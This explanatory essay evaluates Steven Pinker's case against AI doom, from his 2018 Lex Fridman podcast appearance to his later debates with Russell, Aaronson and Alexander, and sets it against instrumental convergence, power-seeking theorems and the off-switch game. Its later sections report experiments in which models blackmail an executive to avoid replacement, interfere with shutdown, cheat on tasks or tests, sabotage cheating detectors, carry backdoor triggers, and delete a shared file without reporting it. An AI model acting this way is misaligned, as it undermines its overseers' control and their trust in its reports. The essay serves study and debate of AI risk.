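# Steven Pinker's case against AI doom on the Lex Fridman podcast, and how it has held up

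## What did Pinker say on the podcast, and where did his arguments come from?

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has argued for more than a decade that AI is very unlikely to enslave humanity or wipe it out. He gave a short version of that case on 17 October 2018 as a guest of Lex Fridman, an engineer then working on autonomous vehicles. The episode, *Steven Pinker* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2018), runs 38 minutes, and more than half of it is about AI and its dangers.

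An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. People who see AI as an existential risk mostly fear a superintelligence whose alignment has failed. Pinker thinks they have misunderstood both intelligence and engineering.

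### The setting

Pinker came to AI from studying the human mind. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, describes his research as covering language, cognition and social relations, and lists *The Language Instinct*, *How the Mind Works* and *The Better Angels of Our Nature* among his dozen books. *Enlightenment Now*, a defense of reason, science and progress that included a discussion of AI, had appeared earlier in 2018. On the episode's page (Lex Fridman Podcast), Fridman credits that book and *Better Angels* with giving him "a sense of optimism grounded in data, science, and reason".

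Pinker had also quarreled with Elon Musk that year. In February 2018, on *Wired*'s podcast *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, he compared fears of AI to the Y2K bug, a computer date error that many expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. Pinker said that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars. According to NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (2018), he also called Musk's warnings hypocritical, since Musk was "the world's most energetic purveyor" of AI.

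Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that "humanity is in deep trouble" if "even Pinker" could not tell narrow AI, such as a car's, from general AI. He said general AI would have a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function", roughly a goal with no natural stopping point. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, sided with Musk and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly on the face of it", because software that drives a car handles one task and has nothing like a mind that could decide to hurt people.

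Eight months later, Fridman read both remarks aloud and asked Pinker what he had meant. Pinker called the tweet "intemperate" and went straight to the larger question of whether AI threatens human existence.

### The case he made

The transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode is machine-generated and has no speaker labels, so readers must infer the speaker from context. This is easy for most of the passages on AI risk because Fridman asks questions and Pinker explains at length.

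Pinker began by saying that people had discussed two kinds of existential threat from AI, both of which he thought "incoherent". One is the fear of a takeover, in which a machine more advanced than humans turns them into pets or slaves, just as humans subjugated animals and less technologically advanced peoples. Pinker replied that this "confuses intelligence with a will to power". He argued that humans have a taste for dominance and exploitation alongside their ability to solve problems because they are products of natural selection, which is a competition. On this argument, a machine will have that drive to dominate only if someone builds it in.

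Behind this is a distinction between goals and means. Intelligence, as Pinker uses the word, is a capacity for reaching goals, and the goals themselves have to come from somewhere else; in a machine they come from the designers. He anticipated one rejoinder, that somebody might tell an AI to maximize its own power source, and dismissed that as a "self evidently idiotic" thing to ask of an autonomous system. (Alignment researchers answer with instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as gaining resources, without anyone's asking for them.)

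The other fear is of what Pinker called collateral damage. Someone gives an AI a harmless goal, such as making paper clips, and it pursues the goal so brilliantly that it turns people into paper clips before anyone can stop it. Or someone asks it to cure cancer, and it uses humans as guinea pigs in lethal experiments. Pinker called such stories "self defeating" because they require designers clever enough to build a machine that cures cancer but too stupid to spell out what they mean by a cure. The machine must also be smart enough to find the cure but unable to work out that killing everyone does not count as one.

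He then returned to Musk's tweet and said that the distinction between special-purpose and general AI was irrelevant. He argued that every engineered system trades off several goals. Carmakers install brakes even though cars are meant to go fast, and a self-driving car taking the shortest route to the airport does not cut across the grass and run people over. Pinker thought this applied even more strongly to general intelligence, because weighing many considerations at once is part of what "intelligence" means. He said a system that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would show "artificial stupidity".

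Pinker was also reassured by how engineers work. He said they do not give a system "massive control before testing it", and he saw no sign that they would start, for instance by letting untested software run an electric power plant. As evidence, he cited charts in *Enlightenment Now* showing steep declines in deaths from plane crashes, car crashes and accidents at work. He attributed these declines to people who lie awake wondering whether their inventions might hurt someone.

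Pinker also did not expect AI to become all-powerful before anyone noticed. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the next; a very fast version is known as "foom" ("fume" in the transcript). Pinker called the idea "fanciful" and a kind of "magical thinking". He argued that deep learning, the method behind the recent progress, trains a system on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and that there aren't hundreds of thousands of problems like curing cancer to train it on.

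Pinker's last argument was that people have a limited "worry budget" and spend it badly, because they fear what they can imagine and take little notice of data. He said terrorism kills about six Americans in a typical year, setting aside 2001, yet had absorbed enormous sums, while people gave far too little thought to pandemics and nuclear war. He wanted to separate threats "close to certainty", such as climate change, from those that are imaginable but have "infinitesimal probabilities". He also feared that a long list of dooms would make people fatalistic, so that they stopped trying to prevent any of them.

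### What he conceded, and how hard Fridman pressed

Pinker said it was "possible in principle" for silicon to do what the brain does, and that nothing mysterious about the brain would prevent it. But he thought the neural networks of 2018 fell well short. They were good at extracting statistical patterns, but most had no real grasp of "who did what to whom". He thought suitable engineering might give them that, but making them bigger would not do so by itself. He mainly doubted that anyone would bother to see the project through. He observed that people still wear cotton and build with wood because an exact synthetic copy isn't worth the trouble when the original is available.

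He also conceded that some engineers might behave irresponsibly, and that law and regulation might be needed to keep them from doing things that are "stupid by their own standards". He said he "would worry" if the culture of engineering changed radically. Weapons were an exception to his argument because their purpose is to destroy. He thought building nuclear weapons had been "a massive mistake", though the work was hard to stop once fear of a Nazi bomb had started it. He rejected the comparison with AI because AI is not meant to destroy.

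These concessions matter for how the case has aged. Pinker's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power is about the nature of intelligence, so whether it is true doesn't change over time. But his claim that engineers will test first depends on how engineers behave, and he said he would think again if that changed.

Fridman did little to challenge Pinker. He introduced Pinker's view as "refreshingly rational", and said that as someone who built autonomous vehicles he found it "a little bit offensive" to suggest that engineers would forget about safety. He did say that nobody yet knew how to build such systems, which made theorizing hard "in either direction". His most pointed question came from Sam Harris, the author and podcaster, who holds that AI will obviously become an existential risk at some point and that people should worry now because nobody knows when. Pinker asked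 what the danger was. Fridman gave the paper clip example, Pinker called it "totally fanciful", and Fridman moved on to ask whether Pinker trusted reason and science to keep technology safe. Pinker's arguments were tested harder in his later debates.

### Where the arguments came from

The phrase "alpha-male psychology" comes from *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), not from the podcast, though people sometimes credit it to the episode. The transcript does include the phrase "will to power" and the remark that intelligence and dominance come bundled together in humans, "particularly in men". Pinker wrote the 2015 piece when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He argued that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and he blamed despots and serial killers on "testosterone-sensitive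 circuits" in one species of primate. He also found it telling that so few prophets of doom imagined an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no wish to dominate anyone.

The confusion is easy to understand because the line has appeared in several places. Shermer (2017) quoted it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* and correctly credited the Edge answer. The editor's introduction to a chapter that Pinker published in 2019, soon after the podcast, also quoted it. Pinker returned to the image himself. A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a link post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him on the mistake of expecting an intelligent tool to develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The 2015 answer may not be the first use, since Edge lists Pinker among the commenters on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk in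 which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier discussed warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Pinker had already made most of the podcast's case in his 2015 answer. He wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He argued that roboticists would build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors, and would have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". He put human-level AI at "the standard 15-to-25 years away", where he said it had always been. The answer also includes an earlier version of the power-source example, in which a machine commandeers energy at the expense of human safety. The worry budget appears only as a complaint that fear of runaway computers was "a waste of emotional energy".

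*Enlightenment Now* expanded these arguments, and the magazine *Popular Science* printed an adaptation of the book's AI passage, *We're told to fear robots*, in spring 2018. The adaptation replaces the alpha male with "a Nietzschean will to power", the wording Pinker later used on Fridman's podcast. Pinker added that jet planes outfly eagles, yet nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle, and that a designed intelligence could as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who cheerfully barbecue themselves for humans to eat. He also described the collateral-damage scenario in full, with one AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level and another that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because it learned about happiness from photographs.

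The book also contains an argument that Pinker only hinted at on the podcast, when he complained that the doom scenarios imagine control over "every molecule in the universe". He thinks it is a fallacy to treat intelligence as one quantity that can grow without limit. He calls it "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular problems, and says it depends on knowledge that must be gained by engaging with the world one domain at a time. Thinking faster would not speed up the experiments needed to gain that knowledge. Pinker borrowed a related point from the computer scientist Ramez Naam: an AI that designed a better chip for itself would still need factories, energy and materials from all over the world to make it.

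The worry budget comes from the same book. In an essay for the *Globe and Mail* adapted from it, Pinker wrote that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". The essay goes further than the podcast on the harm false alarms can do. He argued that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003.

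Pinker's arguments changed little after he talked to Fridman. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his 2019 chapter, repeats whole passages of *Enlightenment Now* but gives more weight to the culture of safety. He wrote that deaths in industrial, domestic and transportation accidents had fallen by more than 95 percent from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. He credited both regulators and engineers with using accident statistics to make technology safer.

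### The later debates

Pinker has since argued the question with three prominent opponents:

- **June 2020: Stuart Russell**, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The two met on the AI Alignment Podcast, which released Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) on 15 June. *Enlightenment Now* had quoted Russell in support of the view that safety is simply part of good engineering, and had named the Future of Life Institute among the organizations devoted to finding new existential threats.
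- **2022: Scott Aaronson**, a theoretical computer scientist. They debated in writing on Aaronson's blog. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander also took part in the wider argument.
- **September to November 2026: Scott Alexander**, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on X, formerly Twitter, on 20 September. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the stage and replied in the magazine *Quillette* on 26 September. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on *Astral Codex Ten* on 6 October. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, responded at length in *Quillette* on 23 November.

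## Would a more intelligent machine seek power?

Pinker argues that humans seek power because of how they evolved. People who won scarce resources and mates left more descendants, so natural selection produced a desire for dominance along with the ability to solve problems. In his view, a machine that proves theorems or plans deliveries has no such history, and only a very foolish designer would make power its goal.

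The principle behind this is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Philosophers of AI call it the orthogonality thesis. In his 2020 conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker called the term a "fancy-schmancy way" of restating David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Pinker takes Hume to mean that reasoning cannot supply the goals it serves. Pinker found the same idea in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The theory requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent, so a perfectly rational agent could count other people's happiness among its goals.

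Russell accepted most of this. He said he didn't know of "any serious thinkers" on existential risk who expected machines to have a will to dominate. But orthogonality also implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness, and alignment researchers worry that a very capable machine could pursue a goal that disregards people. Pinker grants that the ability to reason alone doesn't give anyone moral goals, though he thinks that having to persuade one another pushes beings toward something like the Golden Rule.

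### Power as a means

The main reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume that machines have a drive to dominate. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine would probably treat its own survival as a subgoal, because it can't finish a task once it has stopped running. Russell makes the same point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. He argued that some means, such as resources, help with so many different ends that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

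Suppose an agent completes its task 95% of the time if it stays on, and there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95). If it disables the switch, it succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that always picks the action with the better chance of success will disable the switch. This is true whether the agent is making paper clips or curing cancer, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the task is.

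Designers can penalize the agent for disabling the switch. If the penalty outweighs the 19-percentage-point gain in its chance of success, the agent will leave the switch alone. It will also do so if it has no information about the switch or can't reach it. The example therefore shows that a machine that plans ahead and has finishing its task as its only goal would have an incentive to disable the switch, but not that anyone will build such a machine or that the incentive will outweigh everything else its designers put in.

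Some readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. But by 2020 he had explained one version of the argument to Russell, that a machine would protect itself so it could achieve its goal, and called it fallacious. He said his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down. Engineers could program a phone to whine and disobey as its power ran low, but, he said, "We wouldn't buy one." A honeybee dies when it stings, because evolution shaped it to protect the colony and not itself.

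These examples refute the claim that every intelligent system must, by definition, preserve itself above all else. They weaken Omohundro's claim less. An iPhone doesn't choose among plans by predicting their effects, so it has no use for a subgoal. The bee gives up its life when that serves the colony, as one would expect if survival is only a means. Pinker's remark about buyers is stronger, because customers and companies have good reason to reject machines that resist them, and that pressure is the opposite of natural selection's.

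Russell answered that an agent with any finite list of goals would try to gain computing power and other resources that helped it reach them. If designers forbade it to do one thing, such as spend money, he thought the same argument would apply to whatever they had failed to forbid. He had also compared people facing advanced AI to chimpanzees facing humans, and to Iraqi generals facing the American army in the first Gulf War. Pinker objected that such comparisons "once again assume" that smarter systems will compete with us. That is a fair objection to the comparisons, but the switch example doesn't depend on rivalry, only on a person who might interfere.

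Pinker and Russell agreed more about the odds than about the reasoning. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict further development. He thought this depended on people discussing how the machines could fail.

Pinker's 2026 dispute with Alexander began partly over the psychology of people who worry about AI. Alexander complained on X that Pinker had said, or boosted others who said, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male". Pinker replied that he had criticized ideas, not people, and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paper clip maximizer that uses human bodies as raw material.

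Pinker opened his long November response with the extinction scene from "AI 2027", in which an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills the remaining humans because they have become "too much of an impediment". The scene illustrates instrumental convergence, because the AI takes land and energy for its projects and people are in the way. There are many possible reasons to doubt the story, but the will-to-power argument isn't one of them, since the fictional AI needs no love of domination.

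### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited Pinker's conversation with Russell as one of their sources for the possibility that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines as human. They used a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a list of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

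They defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure it, they averaged over many possible reward functions, asking how well an optimal agent could do from a given state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best total reward the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting in $s$. A state has more power when it gives the agent more options. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

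The theorem then compares options by counting how often each one wins when any reward function's scores are shuffled among the states in every possible way. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, the smaller set never wins a majority of the shuffles. Shutdown usually counts as a single final outcome, while staying on leaves many outcomes open, so staying on tends to win.

An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will head for whichever place scores highest among those where it could end up for good. If there are ten such places, one of which is "off", and ten different scores are shuffled among them, "off" gets the highest score in only a tenth of the shuffles. The agent avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves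 thousands of long-run patterns open. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

This shows that anthropomorphism isn't the only possible source of the worry, but not that real machines will seize control. The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run. Seeking "power" in the technical sense can also be harmless. For example, an optimal robot will tend not to smash a vase immediately, because that would remove options. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power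 would disempower anyone else.

The shuffles matter most for Pinker's argument because the count treats every arrangement of rewards alike, and engineers don't choose goals at random. The paper acknowledges that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", but adds that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Pinker would say that finding one is part of an engineer's job.

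Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The extended result depends on someone being able to redirect the system toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied this to trained systems, where the prediction holds to the extent that they optimize the reward they were trained on. Whether training gives a machine the goal its designers intended is a separate problem.

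### How far does convergence reach?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its basic desires were chosen at random. He found that it would be biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He did not find a bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases gave at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

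The preference Gallow finds for keeping later choices open fits well with Turner's theorem, so the two results conflict less than their titles suggest. The disagreement is over how much to conclude from them. A slight bias toward keeping options open falls far short of a plan to take over the world, and random desires are a poor model of a machine that a company has trained for years to be useful.

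Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have defined the thesis so loosely that it may never have made a real prediction, and that on the best reading it describes AI behavior poorly. Arepo quotes Gallow's warning that "the dangers of artificial intelligence are not easily identified from the armchair". The charge of vagueness has some force against informal versions of the thesis. It doesn't work against Turner's version, which has exact definitions but proves much less than many people want it to.

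### Russell's remedy

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio address that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine would allow people to switch it off if it tried to serve a person's wishes while remaining unsure what those wishes were.

The game has one robot and one human. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −6 to the human, with equal probability, and the robot doesn't know which:

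- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, if the human allows only good actions.

The robot gains 3 by waiting. It has not been separately instructed to obey, and it has no reason to disable the switch, because it learns something it needs to know from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

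The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*, which falls to 2 when *e* is 37.5%. Above that error rate, the robot does better by acting at once. A robot that is sure its action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, and loses by waiting for a fallible one. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

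So the remedy depends on the robot having the right amount of doubt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a related result from Russell and three coauthors, who found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve that person better by sometimes departing from literal instructions than by always following them.

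The game supports Pinker in one respect, since it shows that even a very intelligent machine need not resist shutdown. But it also makes his phrase "built in" look less reassuring. The designers in the earlier example built in only a task and the ability to complete it well, and they would have had to notice the problem to build something else.

### What models have done in tests

Researchers began testing these ideas on language models that act as agents. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model handled email and had a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and came across compromising information about him. When the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini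 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

In a control version with neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, the models behaved almost perfectly. With a threat of replacement alone, many still did harmful things. This difference links the behavior to the situation, since a general tendency to misbehave would also have shown up in the control runs.

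The scenarios were contrived, as Anthropic acknowledged. Its researchers had put the threat and the leverage in the same inbox and left the model few good alternatives, and they knew of no such case in real use. A model might also have treated the scenario as a drama and played the villain. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test, which is some evidence against that explanation. However, a model's statements about what it believes are weak evidence. The high rates also come from scenarios built to produce them, so they don't measure how often a deployed model would blackmail someone.

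Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Models worked through simple tasks and learned that they would be shut down before they finished. Some interfered with the shutdown even when instructed not to. How often they did so varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, reaching 97% of runs for one model with one wording.

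In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that confusion could explain such results. They reran an earlier version of Palisade's test and told the models clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the interference disappeared. On their reading, the models had originally received two conflicting instructions and put the task first. That looks more like Russell's coffee machine than a fear of death. It also partly supports Pinker, because a clearer instruction fixed the problem, though Palisade's later tests suggest that clear wording won't always be enough. All these experiments used models from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

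Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that training could give a model a tendency to seek power even where power doesn't help it reach a goal, a possibility that fits neither Pinker's account nor the standard reply to it. The model might pick up the tendency from a character it has learned to play, or from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Pinker says that a machine will want power only if someone builds the desire in, and on Taylor's account developers could do that without meaning to. Such a model could be dangerous without being superintelligent. If it were very good at a narrow skill such as hacking but poor at judging its chances of success, it could do real harm pursuing a plan that was never going to work.

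## Can safety be engineered in, as Pinker expected?

Pinker thinks a system able to cure cancer would understand that people don't want it to kill the patients. He also trusts engineers to test a system before giving it control over anything important. The two claims have fared differently.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Pinker defends the first claim with his examples of car brakes and a self-driving car that takes the shortest route to the airport without running anyone over. "That's not what we mean by the shortest route when we program it," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In his 2020 conversation with Stuart Russell, he added the examples of the muffler and the catalytic converter, and said that a machine pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent!"

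In these examples, the designers supply the good sense. The car keeps off the grass because someone programmed it to, and without that programming, a better route planner would just find the shortcut across the grass faster. The catalytic converter is also an awkward example, because American carmakers adopted it widely in 1975, after decades of smog, when a 1970 law had forced them to clean up their exhaust.

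Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would want. By that definition, any intelligent machine is safe, but engineers still have to work out how to build one.

Pinker's own view that intelligence can't supply goals makes the difficulty worse. If he is right, a machine could work out what its designers meant by "cure" and still not act on it, because its actions depend on its goals. Early in the podcast, Pinker drew the same distinction for people. He said our genes' "meaning" is to make copies of themselves, but the brains they build set other aims. For example, people who understand evolution may still use contraception.

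Pinker could reasonably answer that if a machine's goal is to do what its user means, greater intelligence makes it safer, because it will be better at working out what the user means. A language model that follows instructions looks much more like such a machine than like a paper clip maximizer. But the argument depends on the developers having given the model that goal.

Russell also rejected Pinker's suggestion that the danger comes from giving a machine only one goal. Any list of goals, he said, amounts to a ranking of possible futures and will always leave things out. Nobody thinks to include the color of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimizer tends to push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme, because doing so helps it achieve the listed goals. Suppose a machine divides a fixed supply of water among farms,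 factories and a river, but its objective counts only the farms and factories. If both can always use more water, the plan that best meets the objective leaves the river dry.

Pinker replied that nobody was building such optimizers. He thought engineers would build tools for specific problems, and he asked whether AI researchers needed a warning against anything so absurd. He then conceded a little, saying "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community".

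### Why training differs from programming

"Its goals will be whatever we set its goals as," Pinker said on the podcast. That describes a conventional program fairly well, since a programmer writes down what it should do. Developers of language models instead choose examples and rewards, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs resemble the examples or earn the rewards. Many different tendencies can produce the same good results in training, and the developers don't choose directly among them.

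Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 60% of the time and tampering with the tests passes 95% of the time, so training will strengthen tampering. If the developers withhold the reward when they catch tampering, its average reward falls to 0.95 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catching it. They have to catch more than about 37% of the tampering for honest work to earn more. Even then, the agent may learn to cheat in ways the checks miss.

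This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. It doesn't require the model to misunderstand anything.

Training a model on one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

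The control experiments are more informative than the headline number. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change, and what the exchange implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase, it almost never gave misaligned answers, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have judged it safe.

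Pinker could fairly reply that no sensible company sets out to train its assistant to sabotage users, and that giving a disturbing answer is different from acting on it. Such a model can also be repaired. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did so with only a few hundred harmless examples. But developers have to notice the problem before they can fix it, and the cause may be less obvious than a file of bad code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in other ways, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating.

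### How often models cheat

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public measure of how often agents do so on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

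In one of Faisal's examples, a small collateral-damage scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Pinker would call that artificial stupidity, and perhaps it was, since the agent may never have checked who needed the file. But the system existed and was capable enough for someone to give it the job, and it still did the damage.

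The 0.8% supports Pinker, because it shows that developers can make cheating rare. The 62.8% counts against the idea that a model able to do the work will automatically have good sense. It is also hard to tell how far a low score on one test carries over to another. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model in the same family before its release, in simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the protective filters off. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two older OpenAI models.

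Clearer instructions can reduce cheating by AI models, but they didn't eliminate it in one study. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first set gave no warning, and 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The second told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer. The third, the strictest, listed forbidden behavior and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Across the three sets, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

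Spelling out the rules therefore eliminated most of the cheating, roughly as Pinker would predict. It is harder for him to explain why eight models still cheated their way to a pass under the strictest instructions, and why four cheated more after a warning. A model might lose track of an instruction during a long task, so not every case shows that it understood the rule and disregarded it, but the designers' plain instructions still didn't prevent all the cheating.

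### Barnett's challenge to the older worries

Language models usually read requests sensibly. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make as many paper clips as possible will probably get advice about wire and machinery, with no suggestion of using people as raw material. Older stories about machines that take a wish literally, such as one that fills the galaxy with smiley faces, now look like poor predictions of how these systems handle language.

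The researcher Matthew Barnett made a more careful version of this point in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023). He argued that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early center of concern about AI, had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. But in his view, GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person, so developers could consult it as a working, if imperfect, specification. Barnett thought this should have made the institute's researchers more optimistic.

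Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting those values into its preferences. Rob Bensinger had made the same point in a 2013 post called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Barnett had anticipated this answer. He was arguing that humans now had a usable way to judge outcomes, which solved part of the problem that Yudkowsky and the others had once treated as difficult. He wasn't accusing them of predicting that AI would fail to understand people.

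Another answer to Barnett is that such a judge has to be right about the unusual cases that a powerful optimizer seeks out. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, which is excellent for ordinary use. But a system that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that the judge approves, and it will tend to pick them if they score well on its task.

Barnett seems right that specifying values has turned out easier than many people feared, and Pinker deserves some credit for finding the literal-minded genie implausible. But Barnett's critics are right that a system can judge outcomes well without being an agent that cares about them. The cheating results fit both views, since today's models mostly do what people mean but sometimes do something else when that scores better.

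### Testing before trusting

Pinker cites the long decline in accidental deaths as evidence that engineers can be trusted. That impressive record shows that a technology can become much safer while becoming more powerful. But engineers achieved much of this by studying accidents. Cars had been on the road for more than half a century before the United States required seat belts in new ones, in 1968, and Pinker mentioned on the podcast that about 40,000 Americans still died on the highways each year. A society can learn from car crashes because each one kills only a few people and the rest can improve the design, but an existential catastrophe might leave no one to learn from it.

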